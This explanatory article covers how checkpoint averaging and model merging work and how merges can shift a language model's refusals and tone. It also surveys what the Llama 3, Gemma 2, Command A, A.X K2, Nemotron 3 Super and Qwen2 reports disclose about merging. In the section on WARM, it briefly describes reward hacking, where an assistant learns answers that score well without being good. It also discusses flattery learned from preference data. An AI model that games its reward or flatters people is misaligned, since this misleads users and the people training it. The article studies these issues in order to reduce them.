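# Checkpoint averaging and model merging: how combining weights changes a language model's values, and what developers disclose about it

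## How averaging the weights of trained models works

Checkpoint averaging and model merging combine several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output for a given input. A developer with four trained versions of a language model can average each weight across the four and release the result. The averaged model needs no further training and takes as much memory and computing time to run as any one of the four. It can still behave differently from all of them, including in its dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing, flattering or favouring one value over another. Researchers use tests to measure these tendencies, which need not reflect any inner belief.

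*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), reports that companies often combine several training runs for the same task to get their best models, and that merged models make up roughly 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models.

### Weights, checkpoints and post-training

A large language model has billions of weights. They start at random values, and training changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

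Developers train a chat assistant in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It then continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example prompts and the answers it should give. In preference training, they use comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on the comparisons directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people prefer, and then uses its scores to train the assistant. Many developers add more reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens those that score well, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

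Much of how an assistant refuses, agrees or advises takes shape in post-training. Developers tend to run the stages of post-training many times, with different data, learning rates (the size of the training steps) or random seeds (which set, among other things, the order of the examples). They end up with many checkpoints but need only one model. They usually keep the checkpoint with the best test score and discard the others. Merging instead combines several checkpoints into one model.

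### Three ways to combine checkpoints

Each checkpoint that goes into a mix is an ingredient, and its share is its mixing weight, written λ. If θ stands for the whole list of a model's weights, then

θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ, where the λs normally add up to 1.

Merging averages the weights at each position separately. If a particular weight is 0.10 in ingredient A and 0.50 in ingredient B, and A's share is 0.3, that weight in the merged model is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.38.

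Checkpoint averaging combines weights saved at different points in a single training run. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work on optimisation by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992. Training steps are noisy because each uses only a small sample of the data, and averaging successive weights smooths out the noise. Izmailov and colleagues kept the learning rate high or cyclical late in training, so that the weights moved around a region of good solutions, and then took the equal average of the checkpoints along the way. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, by more than 1.3%. The averaged networks often did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the training images but better on new images.

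Other versions average a rolling window of the latest checkpoints, or keep an exponential moving average that gives older checkpoints progressively less weight. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested both on seven tasks ranging from translation to medical imaging. Averaging cut the GPU-hours needed to reach a fixed quality target by about 15% and slightly improved final quality. A window of around 1% of the training run worked best. The advantage shrank towards the end of training, which they attribute to the gradual lowering of the learning rate, because this has a similar effect to averaging.

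A model soup averages the weights of models from separate training runs that began at the same weights. The method grew out of ensembling, which averages the outputs of several models given the same question. Ensembles work well, but a developer has to run every model for each question. In *Model Merging*, a tutorial for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone credit Utans with proposing in 1996 to average the weights instead. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the name in *Model soups* (2022). They describe a uniform soup, which averages every run, and a greedy soup, which is built by trying runs in order of their score on held-out data, best first, and keeping each one only if adding it does not lower the score of the averaged model. From 58 fine-tuned versions of one large image model, the greedy procedure kept 14. The soup classified 90.94% of the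 ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 90.72% for the single run with the highest held-out score.

The third operation is a merge with unequal mixing weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey, describes tuning the λs on held-out data. Developers can also set them from estimates of how much each weight matters to the model's output. The models being merged may have learned quite different things from different data, and one may be the model from before fine-tuning. Crisostomi gives the example of a language model that lost some of its ability to follow instructions while learning bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, and regained it when researchers mixed the earlier weights back in.

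Some merging rules are more selective than a weighted sum. They work on the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's starting weights. TIES resets the smallest changes to zero, decides whether each merged weight should go up or down, and combines only the changes in that direction. DARE drops a random part of the changes before merging.

### Why the ingredients must share a starting point

It is rather surprising that averaging weights ever works, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and the average of two good networks is generally useless. For example, suppose network A has two internal units. Unit 1 responds to feature P and has an output weight of +1, and unit 2 responds to feature Q and has an output weight of −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input. In their average, each unit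 responds to a blend of P and Q, but its output weight is 0, the mean of +1 and −1, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

Real networks have an enormous number of such reorderings, and nothing makes two runs from different random starts settle on the same one. Even two runs from the same random start often can't be averaged successfully. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an untrained image network, trained each on the same images in a different random order, and measured the error at points along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For all but the smallest network, the error on that line rose to the level of random guessing. When the copies instead shared the first 3% of training for a small network, or the first 20% for a larger one, the rise in error practically vanished.

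Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share a long stretch of training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur et al., 2020) generally found no rise in error along the straight line between the weights of two such models, and some mixtures along the line did slightly better than either model. Wolfe's *Model Merging* describes similar experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which a straight line of low loss connected fine-tuned versions only if they started from the same pretrained weights.

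The usual picture is a landscape in which height stands for loss. Fine-tunes of one pretrained model lie in the same valley, and the points between them are in the valley too. Song and Zheng give a bound that makes the picture more exact. For two models θ₁ and θ₂ and their equal average,

loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (C/8) × (distance between θ₁ and θ₂)²,

where C limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. Doubling the distance between the ingredients makes the permitted damage four times as large, so it helps that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. A shared start is no guarantee, though. Wortsman and colleagues saw the error rise between fine-tunes from the same start when the learning rate was high, and the greedy soup left those runs out because their scores were also lower.

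Averaging seems to work better on larger models. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the 2018 averaging paper, gave two reasons in an overview that Jacob Morrison co-wrote for the newsletter *Interconnects*. A bigger model has more settings of its weights that fit the data, so its regions of low loss are larger. Developers also rarely train very large models to completion, which leaves more for averaging to improve.

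All of these results concern loss or accuracy, which aggregate over many examples. Two models in the same valley can have nearly equal loss and still respond differently to a few sensitive prompts, because those prompts contribute very little to the total. A low-loss path between two models is therefore some evidence that their mixture will be competent, but much weaker evidence about what it will refuse.

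### What an average keeps

A simple model helps to see which parts of training survive. Write each ingredient as the starting weights, plus a change that all the runs learned in common, plus a private remainder:

θᵢ = θ₀ + s + εᵢ.

Here θ₀ is the shared start and s the shared change, and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to run i, for instance because it saw the examples in another order. Take n ingredients with equal mixing weights of 1/n. The average is

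θ_merged = θ₀ + s + (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n.

Averaging preserves the shared change in full, since each of the n ingredients contributes 1/n of it. If the changes unique to each ingredient are independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ in each position, their variances add, so their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves a variance of σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging four ingredients therefore halves the standard deviation, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter.

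Unequal mixing weights still preserve the full shared change, as long as the λs add up to 1, but they reduce the noise less than equal weights do. The spread of the noise is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared λs. For two models weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the spread is 0.76σ, compared with 0.71σ for an even split.

The weakest assumption in this derivation is that the private parts are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four ingredients reduces the noise only to 0.79σ, and no number of ingredients can reduce it below 0.71σ. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) found the same structure in the expected error of a merged model's predictions. Averaging M models divides the variance of the predictions by M but adds a covariance term that grows as the models become more similar. Checkpoints from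 one run are very similar because they share their settings and data order, which is why Ramé and colleagues preferred separate runs with varied settings. Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging two fine-tunes helped more when their weight differences pointed in more different directions.

Averaging does not reduce an error that all the averaged models share. In the analysis by Ramé and colleagues, this error is the bias term, which stays the same however many models are averaged. They illustrate it with coloured images of digits, where colour correlates with the correct label in training and the correlation is reversed in the test. Averaging fails there because every run has learned to rely on colour. The same should hold for dispositions. If a set of preference data rewards flattery and every run picks it up, the flattery is part of the shared component s, and the average keeps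 all of it. If only one run in four becomes flattering because of its random seed, an equal average of the four keeps about a quarter of that change in the weights.

When developers deliberately train the ingredient models on different things, the weight changes unique to each model are no longer noise. For example, a developer may merge a model trained to refuse strictly with one trained on ordinary helpful conversations. The merged weights include each model's unique change multiplied by its coefficient λ, which the developer chooses.

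### A worked example: one borderline prompt

Suppose two models are asked a question that reasonable developers might disagree about answering, such as the lethal dose of a common medicine. The refusal margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model refuses, so a margin m corresponds to a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). A margin of 0 means an even chance, and a positive margin means the model is more likely to refuse than not. Ingredient A, trained on one dataset, has a margin of +2 and refuses about 88% of the time. Ingredient B, trained on another, has a margin of −1 and refuses about 27% of the time.

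If the margin changed linearly with the mixing weight, a mix with share λ of A would have a margin of 2λ − (1 − λ) = 3λ − 1.

| Share of A (λ) | Refusal margin | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | +2.0 | 88% |

Between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, the more frequent response changes from answering to refusing, even though the two datasets stay the same. A developer might pick one of these values because it scored better on a coding test, without checking how often the model refuses.

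The straight line is an assumption. Its best support is a result that Ramé and colleagues adapted from earlier work: when the ingredients lie close together, the output of the averaged weights equals the average of the ingredients' outputs, up to an error that grows with the square of the distance between them. The line is therefore a fair first guess for nearby fine-tunes but may be badly off for distant ones. In the soup experiments, ensembles beat soups at high learning rates, so averaging weights did not give the same results as averaging outputs. Wortsman and colleagues also compared an ensemble and a soup of 20 models that differed only in their seed. The ensemble improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but the soup did not have the same effect. A chance of refusal is also a matter of confidence, so this is discouraging for anyone who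 wants to predict refusal rates by averaging. Researchers who merged a safe language model with a misaligned one have also measured departures from the line directly.

### What the training data leave open

The example relies on two datasets, but even with one, the training data doesn't fully determine the merged model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, 72 times on the same ImageNet images with varying settings. The best single run got 80.38% right on the standard test. A uniform soup, which averages the weights of all 72, got 79.97%, and a greedy soup, which kept five runs, got 81.03%. On five harder test sets with unusual images, the uniform soup did better, averaging 51.45% to the greedy soup's 50.75%. Adding the candidates to the greedy soup in a random order also changed the scores slightly.

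So a dataset doesn't determine the mixing weights or which runs the developer kept. A developer with 58 runs, as in the larger soup experiment, could form about 290 quadrillion different equal-weight averages. Someone who had the complete training data and could repeat every run exactly would still not know which average the developer released.

Training data alone doesn't determine a model, even without merging, because the seed and learning rate also affect the result. An equal average of similar runs cancels some of the accidents of individual runs, so it depends more on what every run learned from the data. Merging makes a model harder to explain from its data mainly when the merge is selective or unequal and the ingredients were trained differently. The mixing weight then pushes behaviour in a consistent direction, much as adding more examples of one kind would, but it appears in no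 dataset that an outsider could inspect.

An outsider would need the merge recipe: which models were merged, their mixing weights, the merging rule, the test used to decide which models to keep, and when in the training pipeline the merge happened. Developers' publications fall into three grades by how much of this they disclose.

At the lowest grade, the developer does not mention merging but may still have done it. A merged model has the same architecture and size as the models it combines, so its file gives no obvious sign of how the developer made it.

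At the middle grade, a publication discloses that the released weights are an average, and perhaps at which stage they were merged, but doesn't give readers enough detail to rebuild the model or measure how the merge changed it. Publications that give the mixing weights but withhold the models that were averaged also belong here, because the mixing weights are of little use without those models. The technical reports on Llama 3, Qwen2 and Tülu 3 all discuss merging, in varying detail.

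At the highest grade of disclosure, the developer publishes both the recipe and the models that were merged. Anyone can then repeat the merge, which Crisostomi notes is possible on consumer hardware, sometimes without a GPU. They can also run the same refusal or flattery test on each original model and on the merged one, and try other values of λ to see how much the developer's choice mattered.

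## Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Command A: averaging reported without the full recipe

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 language models, whose weights it published that year, describes most of the training in detail. It gives the learning rate and number of steps for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the largest models, the loss settings for preference training, and the average number of turns in the conversations that human raters compared. It covers averaging in one sentence, in section 4.1.5. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged models it had trained with "various versions of data or hyperparameters" (training settings such as the learning rate).

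Meta's sentence does show that some of the ingredients saw different data, so the averaging combined what the models learned from different datasets, in proportions set by the mixing weights, as well as reducing random variation between runs. Meta doesn't disclose those weights, the number of ingredients, the data behind each one or the test used to decide which to keep. The word "average" suggests equal shares, but Meta cites both Izmailov and colleagues, who averaged checkpoints from one run, and Wortsman and colleagues, whose greedy soup discarded 44 of its 58 candidates. The sentence could describe an equal average of three runs or a careful choice of five runs out of fifty.

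Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with a reward model stage, a supervised stage and a DPO stage. If it averaged at every stage of every round, Llama 3's development involved up to eighteen merges. An early merge could also affect the final model indirectly, because Meta used the best models from one round to write training answers for the next.

The report's data tables are less useful than they seem. Meta publishes one breakdown of its supervised fine-tuning data: about 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code, and small shares for the rest. The models it averaged were trained on "various versions of data", so they can't all have had this breakdown. The differences could easily affect tone as well as skill. For example, Meta found that its early data led to an overly apologetic tone, and adjusted the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". If it trained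 one of the averaged models before this correction and another after it, the average would probably apologise at a rate somewhere between the two, and readers couldn't tell why from the tables.

### Averaging reward models

Meta's mention of reward models matters because Meta used Llama 3's reward model to select many of the examples the assistant learned from. For each prompt written by human annotators, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its latest chat model, scored them with the reward model, and kept the best one as a training example. Meta also used reward scores to filter its data, counting an example as high quality if its score fell in the top quarter.

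An average of reward models therefore changes the dataset, and the dataset then changes the assistant. The effect can be abrupt, because the selection keeps one answer and drops the others. Take an invented case with two candidate answers to a question about medicine doses. Answer X is cautious and refers the user to a pharmacist, and answer Y gives the figures. Reward model A scores X at 2.0 and Y at 1.0. Reward model B, trained on other comparisons, scores X at 0.5 and Y at 1.2. If scores blend linearly, an average with share λ of A gives

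score of X = 0.5 + 1.5λ and score of Y = 1.2 − 0.2λ.

The two answers tie at λ = 0.41. At λ = 0.40 the answer that gives the figures goes into the training set, and at λ = 0.45 the cautious one does. A small change in the mixing weight has no effect on most prompts but reverses which answer is chosen on a few. Someone with the finished dataset would see the chosen answers but could not tell that a merge had affected the choice.

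The best-known case for averaging reward models is *WARM* (2024), by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, whose title stands for weight averaged reward models. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which an assistant learns to produce answers that score well without being good. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged the weights. A single reward model partly memorises inconsistent human judgements and is unreliable on answers unlike those it trained on. Separate runs make partly different mistakes of this kind, and averaging dilutes them. In summarisation experiments, raters preferred summaries from an assistant trained against the average to those from an assistant trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. (The rater was itself a model, as is common in this kind of experiment.)

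These results are a good reason to average reward models, though the average keeps any bias they all learned, such as rewarding flattery. Meta doesn't cite *WARM* or any measurements of its own for this step, so readers can't tell how much averaging changed Llama 3's reward model.

### Gemma 2 and WARP

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google, 2024) is about as brief as Meta's report. It reports that the team averaged models from runs of its post-training pipeline with different hyperparameters. Unlike Meta's report, it doesn't mention varying the data, so the averaged models may have been more alike than Meta's. For the method, it cites *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024). In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model that is learning to act, which here is the assistant.

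WARP addresses a trade-off in RLHF. Training an assistant hard against a reward model raises its scores but can erode what it learned earlier, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. A strong penalty protects earlier learning but limits the reward. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues merge weights at three points to get more reward for the same drift.

1. During each run, they measure drift from a moving average of the assistant's own recent weights. Since this reference point slowly follows the assistant, the penalty restrains it less and less as training goes on.
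2. After several independent runs, they merge the resulting assistants. They interpolate along an arc instead of a straight line, because a straight average of changes that point in different directions is shorter than the changes themselves. Two changes of equal length at right angles have a midpoint only 71% as long, whereas an arc preserves the length.
3. They then mix the merged assistant with the supervised model from which the runs began: θ = (1 − η)θ_start + ηθ_merged. A small η keeps the result close to the supervised model, and a large η keeps more of what the reward model taught.

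The whole cycle can repeat, with the result of one pass as the start of the next.

The last step matters most for an assistant's values. With η at 0.5, the model keeps half of the change that RLHF made to its weights, including whatever it learned from the reward model about refusing or agreeing. A developer can therefore increase or reduce the influence of its human raters after training. Google's citation doesn't establish that it did this for Gemma 2. The company's description fits merging independent runs, but omits η, the number of runs and the mixing weights.

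### How Cohere merged specialists into Command A

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, is much more open about merging. *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion weights and calls its training the first large-scale attempt to combine several parallel tracks of specialist models. Meta had also trained specialists for Llama 3, one for code and one for languages other than English, but describes using them to improve the training data, by collecting better annotations and, for code, writing training answers, whereas Cohere merged its specialists' weights into the model itself.

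The process has six steps.

1. Cohere fine-tuned the pretrained model into a general assistant that follows instructions.
2. It made six copies and fine-tuned each on its own mixture of data. The specialisms were code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and general work on long texts.
3. It averaged the six into one model, which it calls the SFT soup.
4. It made six copies of that soup and trained them further in the same specialisms with preference training or reinforcement learning.
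5. It averaged these into a second soup.
6. It trained this second soup again, in a stage it calls polishing, to improve style and agreement with human preferences.

Command A thus combines separately trained specialists twice, and some of those specialists are themselves merges. For the code specialist, Cohere trained runs that differed only in their random seeds and averaged the best two or three. After reinforcement learning, it mixed the resulting model with the checkpoint that training had started from, which is WARP's last step. For the multilingual specialist, averaging across seeds helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference training.

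Because these merges are weighted sums, a merge of merged models is equivalent to a single merge. If a code specialist is an equal average of two runs and has a share of 0.2 in the soup, each run has a share of 0.1. Cohere gives this as a reason to prefer plain averaging, along with its finding that more complex methods, including interpolation along an arc, brought no significant gain. The simplification works only within one soup. Command A went through six separate courses of further training between its first soup and its second, so no single list of mixing weights describes it.

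Cohere set the shares by hand. Its staff raised the share of a specialist whose subject was doing poorly, and also tried many small variations on the best mixture so far. Raising a specialist's share usually improved its own subject, but the loss elsewhere was "much less predictable". Some loss is built in, since the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose all six specialists start with equal shares of 16.7%, and a developer who wants better code raises the code specialist to 25%, taking equally from the rest. The safety specialist's share falls by a tenth, to 15%, even though the developer made no decision about safety.

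Cohere also built merges that left out one specialist model at a time. If mathematics scores rose when, say, the multilingual specialist was missing, the two were interfering with each other. Small differences in formatting between the specialists' training data sometimes caused this. Cohere responded by giving each specialist a little data from the other fields, and concluded that consistency among the specialists mattered more than how good each one was. Merging in the strongest mathematics specialist sometimes gave a worse result than merging in a more moderate one.

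The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists on their own tests, and most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's. Code scores fell the most. Even large changes to the mixing weights moved the scores in a subject by only 2–3%. This stability is reassuring for a developer who worries about breaking the model, but average scores are weak evidence about dispositions. Cohere's discussion of these results gives no separate figure for safety.

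Command A's final scores don't show how much the mixing weights affected its refusals, because Cohere polished the model after merging. The polished model wrongly refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test for excessive refusal, and 7.1% of those in Cohere's own, harder set. Cohere introduced polishing partly to repair damage from merging, and credits it with the biggest effect on whether the model responds safely and helpfully. The mixing weights may have had a modest effect on refusals, or polishing may have corrected a large one. Telling which would require running the same refusal test on the specialist models, each merged model and the polished model.

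Cohere describes its method in detail, but its main text gives no mixing weights for either soup. It says that about 500 evaluation metrics informed the final model, but not how Cohere traded one against another. This omission matters more than it would with one metric, because a developer with 500 scores and slightly different priorities would choose a different mixture of the same specialists.

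### Averaged base models in 2026

Developers also average checkpoints during pretraining, before the model has become an assistant. At the end of pretraining Llama 3, Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and averaged checkpoints from this last phase to make the base model, the pretrained network from which post-training starts. The report gives the length of the phase as 40 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). That is puzzling, because Meta had by then raised its batch size to 16 million tokens, so the phase would have lasted only two or three training steps. Either the batches were smaller at the end or the figure is a misprint, and a reader can't work out which checkpoints were averaged in either case.

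Two reports from 2026 are far more specific. The *A.X K2 Technical Report*, from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion weights. This kind of model is a network with many internal sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. (Cohere's specialists, by contrast, are whole models.) As the last step of pretraining, SK Telecom averaged the final six checkpoints. They were 25 steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so the six together span about 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. SK Telecom found that including the router's weights helped, and it gave recent checkpoints larger shares under a scheme it writes as 1 − √(·). It reports that the average consistently beat every single checkpoint in the window, but gives no scores alongside that claim.

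*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports scores from NVIDIA's test of checkpoint averaging on a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion weights. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. Throughout pretraining, it tried averages over the latest 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens (about 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints) and scored them on 12 named benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reading and common sense. While the learning rate was constant, the best average scored 2 to 4 points above the latest checkpoint. A little of that margin probably comes from comparing the best of three averages with a single model on the same tests. The margin shrank once NVIDIA began to lower the learning rate, and it had nearly vanished by the end of training.

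NVIDIA originally averaged checkpoints to save computing time. To judge how good a half-trained model is, developers often make a copy and train it for a while with a falling learning rate, which removes noise from the weights. Averaging gives a similar measure of quality with almost no extra computing, and NVIDIA estimates that it could save about 16% of the computation for pretraining. NVIDIA also used averaging to produce the base model that it passed on to post-training, which was a merge over 500 billion tokens of training.

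The reason averaging can imitate a falling learning rate is simple algebra. Suppose that training moves the weights from checkpoint a to checkpoint b by a change u, and from b to checkpoint c by a change v. Then b = a + u and c = a + u + v, and

λ_a·a + λ_b·b + λ_c·c = a + (λ_b + λ_c)u + λ_c·v.

With equal shares, the average keeps two thirds of u and one third of v. This is roughly what the developer would get by taking smaller and smaller steps, though smaller steps would also have changed the steps that followed. NVIDIA chose its shares to imitate a schedule in which the learning rate is proportional to 1 − √t, where t is the fraction of the decay that has passed. The rate falls steeply at first, so the oldest checkpoint gets the largest share.

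SK Telecom's scheme has nearly the same name but the opposite effect, because it gives the newest checkpoint the largest share. The table applies both ideas to six checkpoints. In the left-hand column, each checkpoint's share is proportional to 1 − √(age/6), where age is the number of checkpoints back from the newest.

| Checkpoint | Shares that shrink with age | Shares that imitate the 1 − √t decay |
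|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 3% | 41% |
| Second | 7% | 17% |
| Third | 11% | 13% |
| Fourth | 16% | 11% |
| Fifth | 23% | 10% |
| Newest | 39% | 9% |

These numbers are calculated examples and don't come from either company. SK Telecom leaves the expression under the root blank, so its six shares could differ from the left-hand column. NVIDIA names its formula and window size but doesn't list the shares. These gaps are small because anyone with the checkpoints could try the few plausible versions and compare the results with the released weights. The missing checkpoints are a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA's list of released models includes the finished base model but none of the copies it averaged.

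### Are base-model merges better documented?

| Merge | Ingredients | What differs between them | Mixing weights | Test for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base model | Number not given | Time within the last phase of one run | "Average" | Not given |
| Llama 3, post-training | Number not given | Data or hyperparameters | "Average" | Not given |
| Gemma 2, post-training | Number not given | Hyperparameters | "Average" | Not given |
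| Command A, each soup | Six specialists | Subject, data and training method | Set by hand, no values in the main text | About 500 metrics, priorities not given |
| A.X K2, base model | Six checkpoints | 25 steps of one run | Formula, partly stated | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Super, base model | About 20 checkpoints | 1,000 steps of one run | Formula named | Mean of 12 named benchmarks |

This evidence suggests that developers disclose more about merging base models than about merging post-trained ones. The two merges that an outsider could come closest to repeating are both of base models. But both are from 2026, so the date could explain the difference as well as the training stage, and six merges from five companies are a small sample. The gap is narrow in the Llama 3 report, which covers both kinds of averaging. Meta gives each a sentence, and the one about the base model is more useful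 mainly because it ties the averaged checkpoints to a single run.

A base-model merge is also easier to describe. Its ingredients are checkpoints from a single training run, so they can be specified with a starting point, a spacing and a formula. Cohere would have to describe twelve specialists, the data for each, several inner merges and a manual search through hundreds of scores. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep post-training data private, and a list of ingredients would reveal some of it. Even so, Cohere could have published two lists of six numbers, and Meta could have stated how many models it averaged.

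The imbalance matters because the well-documented merges can change a model's values the least. Neighbouring checkpoints of a base model have seen almost the same data, so averaging them mostly removes noise. The post-training merges in Llama 3 and Command A, about which the public has the least information, combine models that learned from different examples of how to answer people, so the mixing weights can shift refusals, tone and advice.

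The reports on the two 2026 models don't state whether anyone merged weights after pretraining. SK Telecom's chapter on post-training describes two stages of supervised fine-tuning and several of reinforcement learning. Its "Think-Fusion" method is training on paired answers, with and without visible reasoning, rather than a merge of weights. NVIDIA's overview lists supervised fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning and a final repair of the component that predicts several tokens at once. Neither account mentions a merge. Both companies described how they averaged their base models, which makes an undisclosed later merge somewhat less likely.

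## Qwen2: merging built into preference training

Meta, Google and Cohere merged models that had already finished a stage of training, but Alibaba's Qwen team merges during training. An optimizer is the procedure that turns each batch of examples into a change in the weights. For Qwen2, a family of language models released in 2024, the team used an unusual one. At every step of preference training, it adds a little of the change that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had made earlier.

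### The alignment tax

Preference training can make a model worse at things it could already do, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) list lower scores on standard benchmarks, much longer answers, and answers that unexpectedly switch language as symptoms. This probably happens because preference data reward answers that raters like, and few examples exercise a skill such as arithmetic, so training can overwrite weights that the skill depends on.

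The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, whose strength is set by β in DPO. When Lu and colleagues raised β, benchmark scores improved but answers did worse with the judge, and lowering it did the reverse. Averaging the finished model with the SFT model produced a similar tradeoff. They reasoned that merging at every step can influence what the model learns next, whereas a single merge can only mix two fixed sets of abilities.

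### What the optimizer does at each step

1. Before preference training starts, the developer subtracts the pretrained weights from the SFT weights and stores the result, τ = θ_SFT − θ_base. This is the SFT difference.
2. For each batch, the optimizer computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to reduce the loss. It keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v.
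3. It works out a proposed change, Δ = −η·m/√(v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Up to this point it is identical to Adam, a standard optimizer.
4. It keeps only a fraction p of the entries in Δ and in τ, and sets the rest to zero. One version, OnDARE, picks the survivors at random, and the other, OnTIES, keeps the largest. (The names come from the DARE and TIES merging rules.)
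5. It adds what is left to the current weights: θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α)·keep(Δ) + α·keep(τ). If the two terms have opposite signs for some weight, OnTIES uses only the larger one.

The developer therefore chooses a version and sets two parameters. The reserve rate p controls how much of each change is kept, and the merging weight α controls how much of the SFT difference is added.

It is tempting to describe the last term as a pull back towards the SFT model, but that is not quite right. Lu and colleagues began with a full merge at every step. If every entry is kept, that merge comes to

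θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α)Δ + α(τ − τ_now),

where τ_now is the current model's own difference from the pretrained weights. The last term is a true pull, because it vanishes when the model is back at the SFT weights. This version was unstable and needed an extra copy of the pretrained weights in memory, so they dropped τ_now. What remains is a constant push in the direction that SFT took. Preference training starts from the SFT model, so the push carries the weights further along that direction, past the SFT model.

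### One step on four weights

The numbers below are invented, with p = 0.5 and α = 0.2. This α is far larger than a developer would use, so that the effect is visible. Suppose OnDARE happens to keep the first and third entries of Δ and the first two of τ. OnTIES keeps the same entries because they are the largest.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
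| After SFT | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| SFT difference τ | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Current weights | 0.62 | −0.28 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Proposed change Δ | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Next weights, Adam | 0.600 | −0.290 | 0.160 | 0.260 |
| Next weights, OnDARE | 0.624 | −0.300 | 0.154 | 0.250 |
| Next weights, OnTIES | 0.640 | −0.300 | 0.154 | 0.250 |

The preference update would lower weight 1, but SFT had raised it. OnDARE adds 0.8 × (−0.02) and 0.2 × 0.10, so the weight rises slightly. OnTIES discards the preference update for this weight and applies only the SFT change. Weight 2 changes only because of SFT, weight 3 only because of the preference data, and weight 4 does not change.

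### What Lu and colleagues measured

They ran DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the answers. They started from SFT versions of Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion and 7 billion weights, and from Meta's finished Llama 3 assistant, which has 8 billion. For Llama 3, the "SFT difference" therefore also includes the effect of Meta's own preference training.

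The table gives two scores for each model. The first averages 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, together with a test for unwanted language switching. The second is the MT-Bench score, for which GPT-4 marks the model's answers out of 10.

| | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8 / 4.37 | 57.3 / 6.97 | 57.7 / 7.97 |
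| Standard optimizer (AdamW) | 41.8 / 4.59 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 58.0 / 8.04 |
| AdamW, then averaged with the starting model | 42.0 / 4.56 | 58.2 / 6.90 | 56.8 / 8.15 |
| OnTIES | 42.1 / 4.74 | 58.9 / 7.10 | 58.0 / 8.20 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.83 | 59.5 / 7.30 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

OnDARE came out best in every column. Its lead over AdamW on MT-Bench was 0.12 to 0.24, and Lu and colleagues put the noise in that score at about 0.05, so the improvement is probably real. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a GPT-4 judge, are weaker. OnDARE's gains on the two Qwen models were smaller than the noise of about 0.5 points. The main table and the appendix swap the scores of the two online optimizers on Llama 3, so OnDARE's gain there was either 1.57 or 0.84 points.

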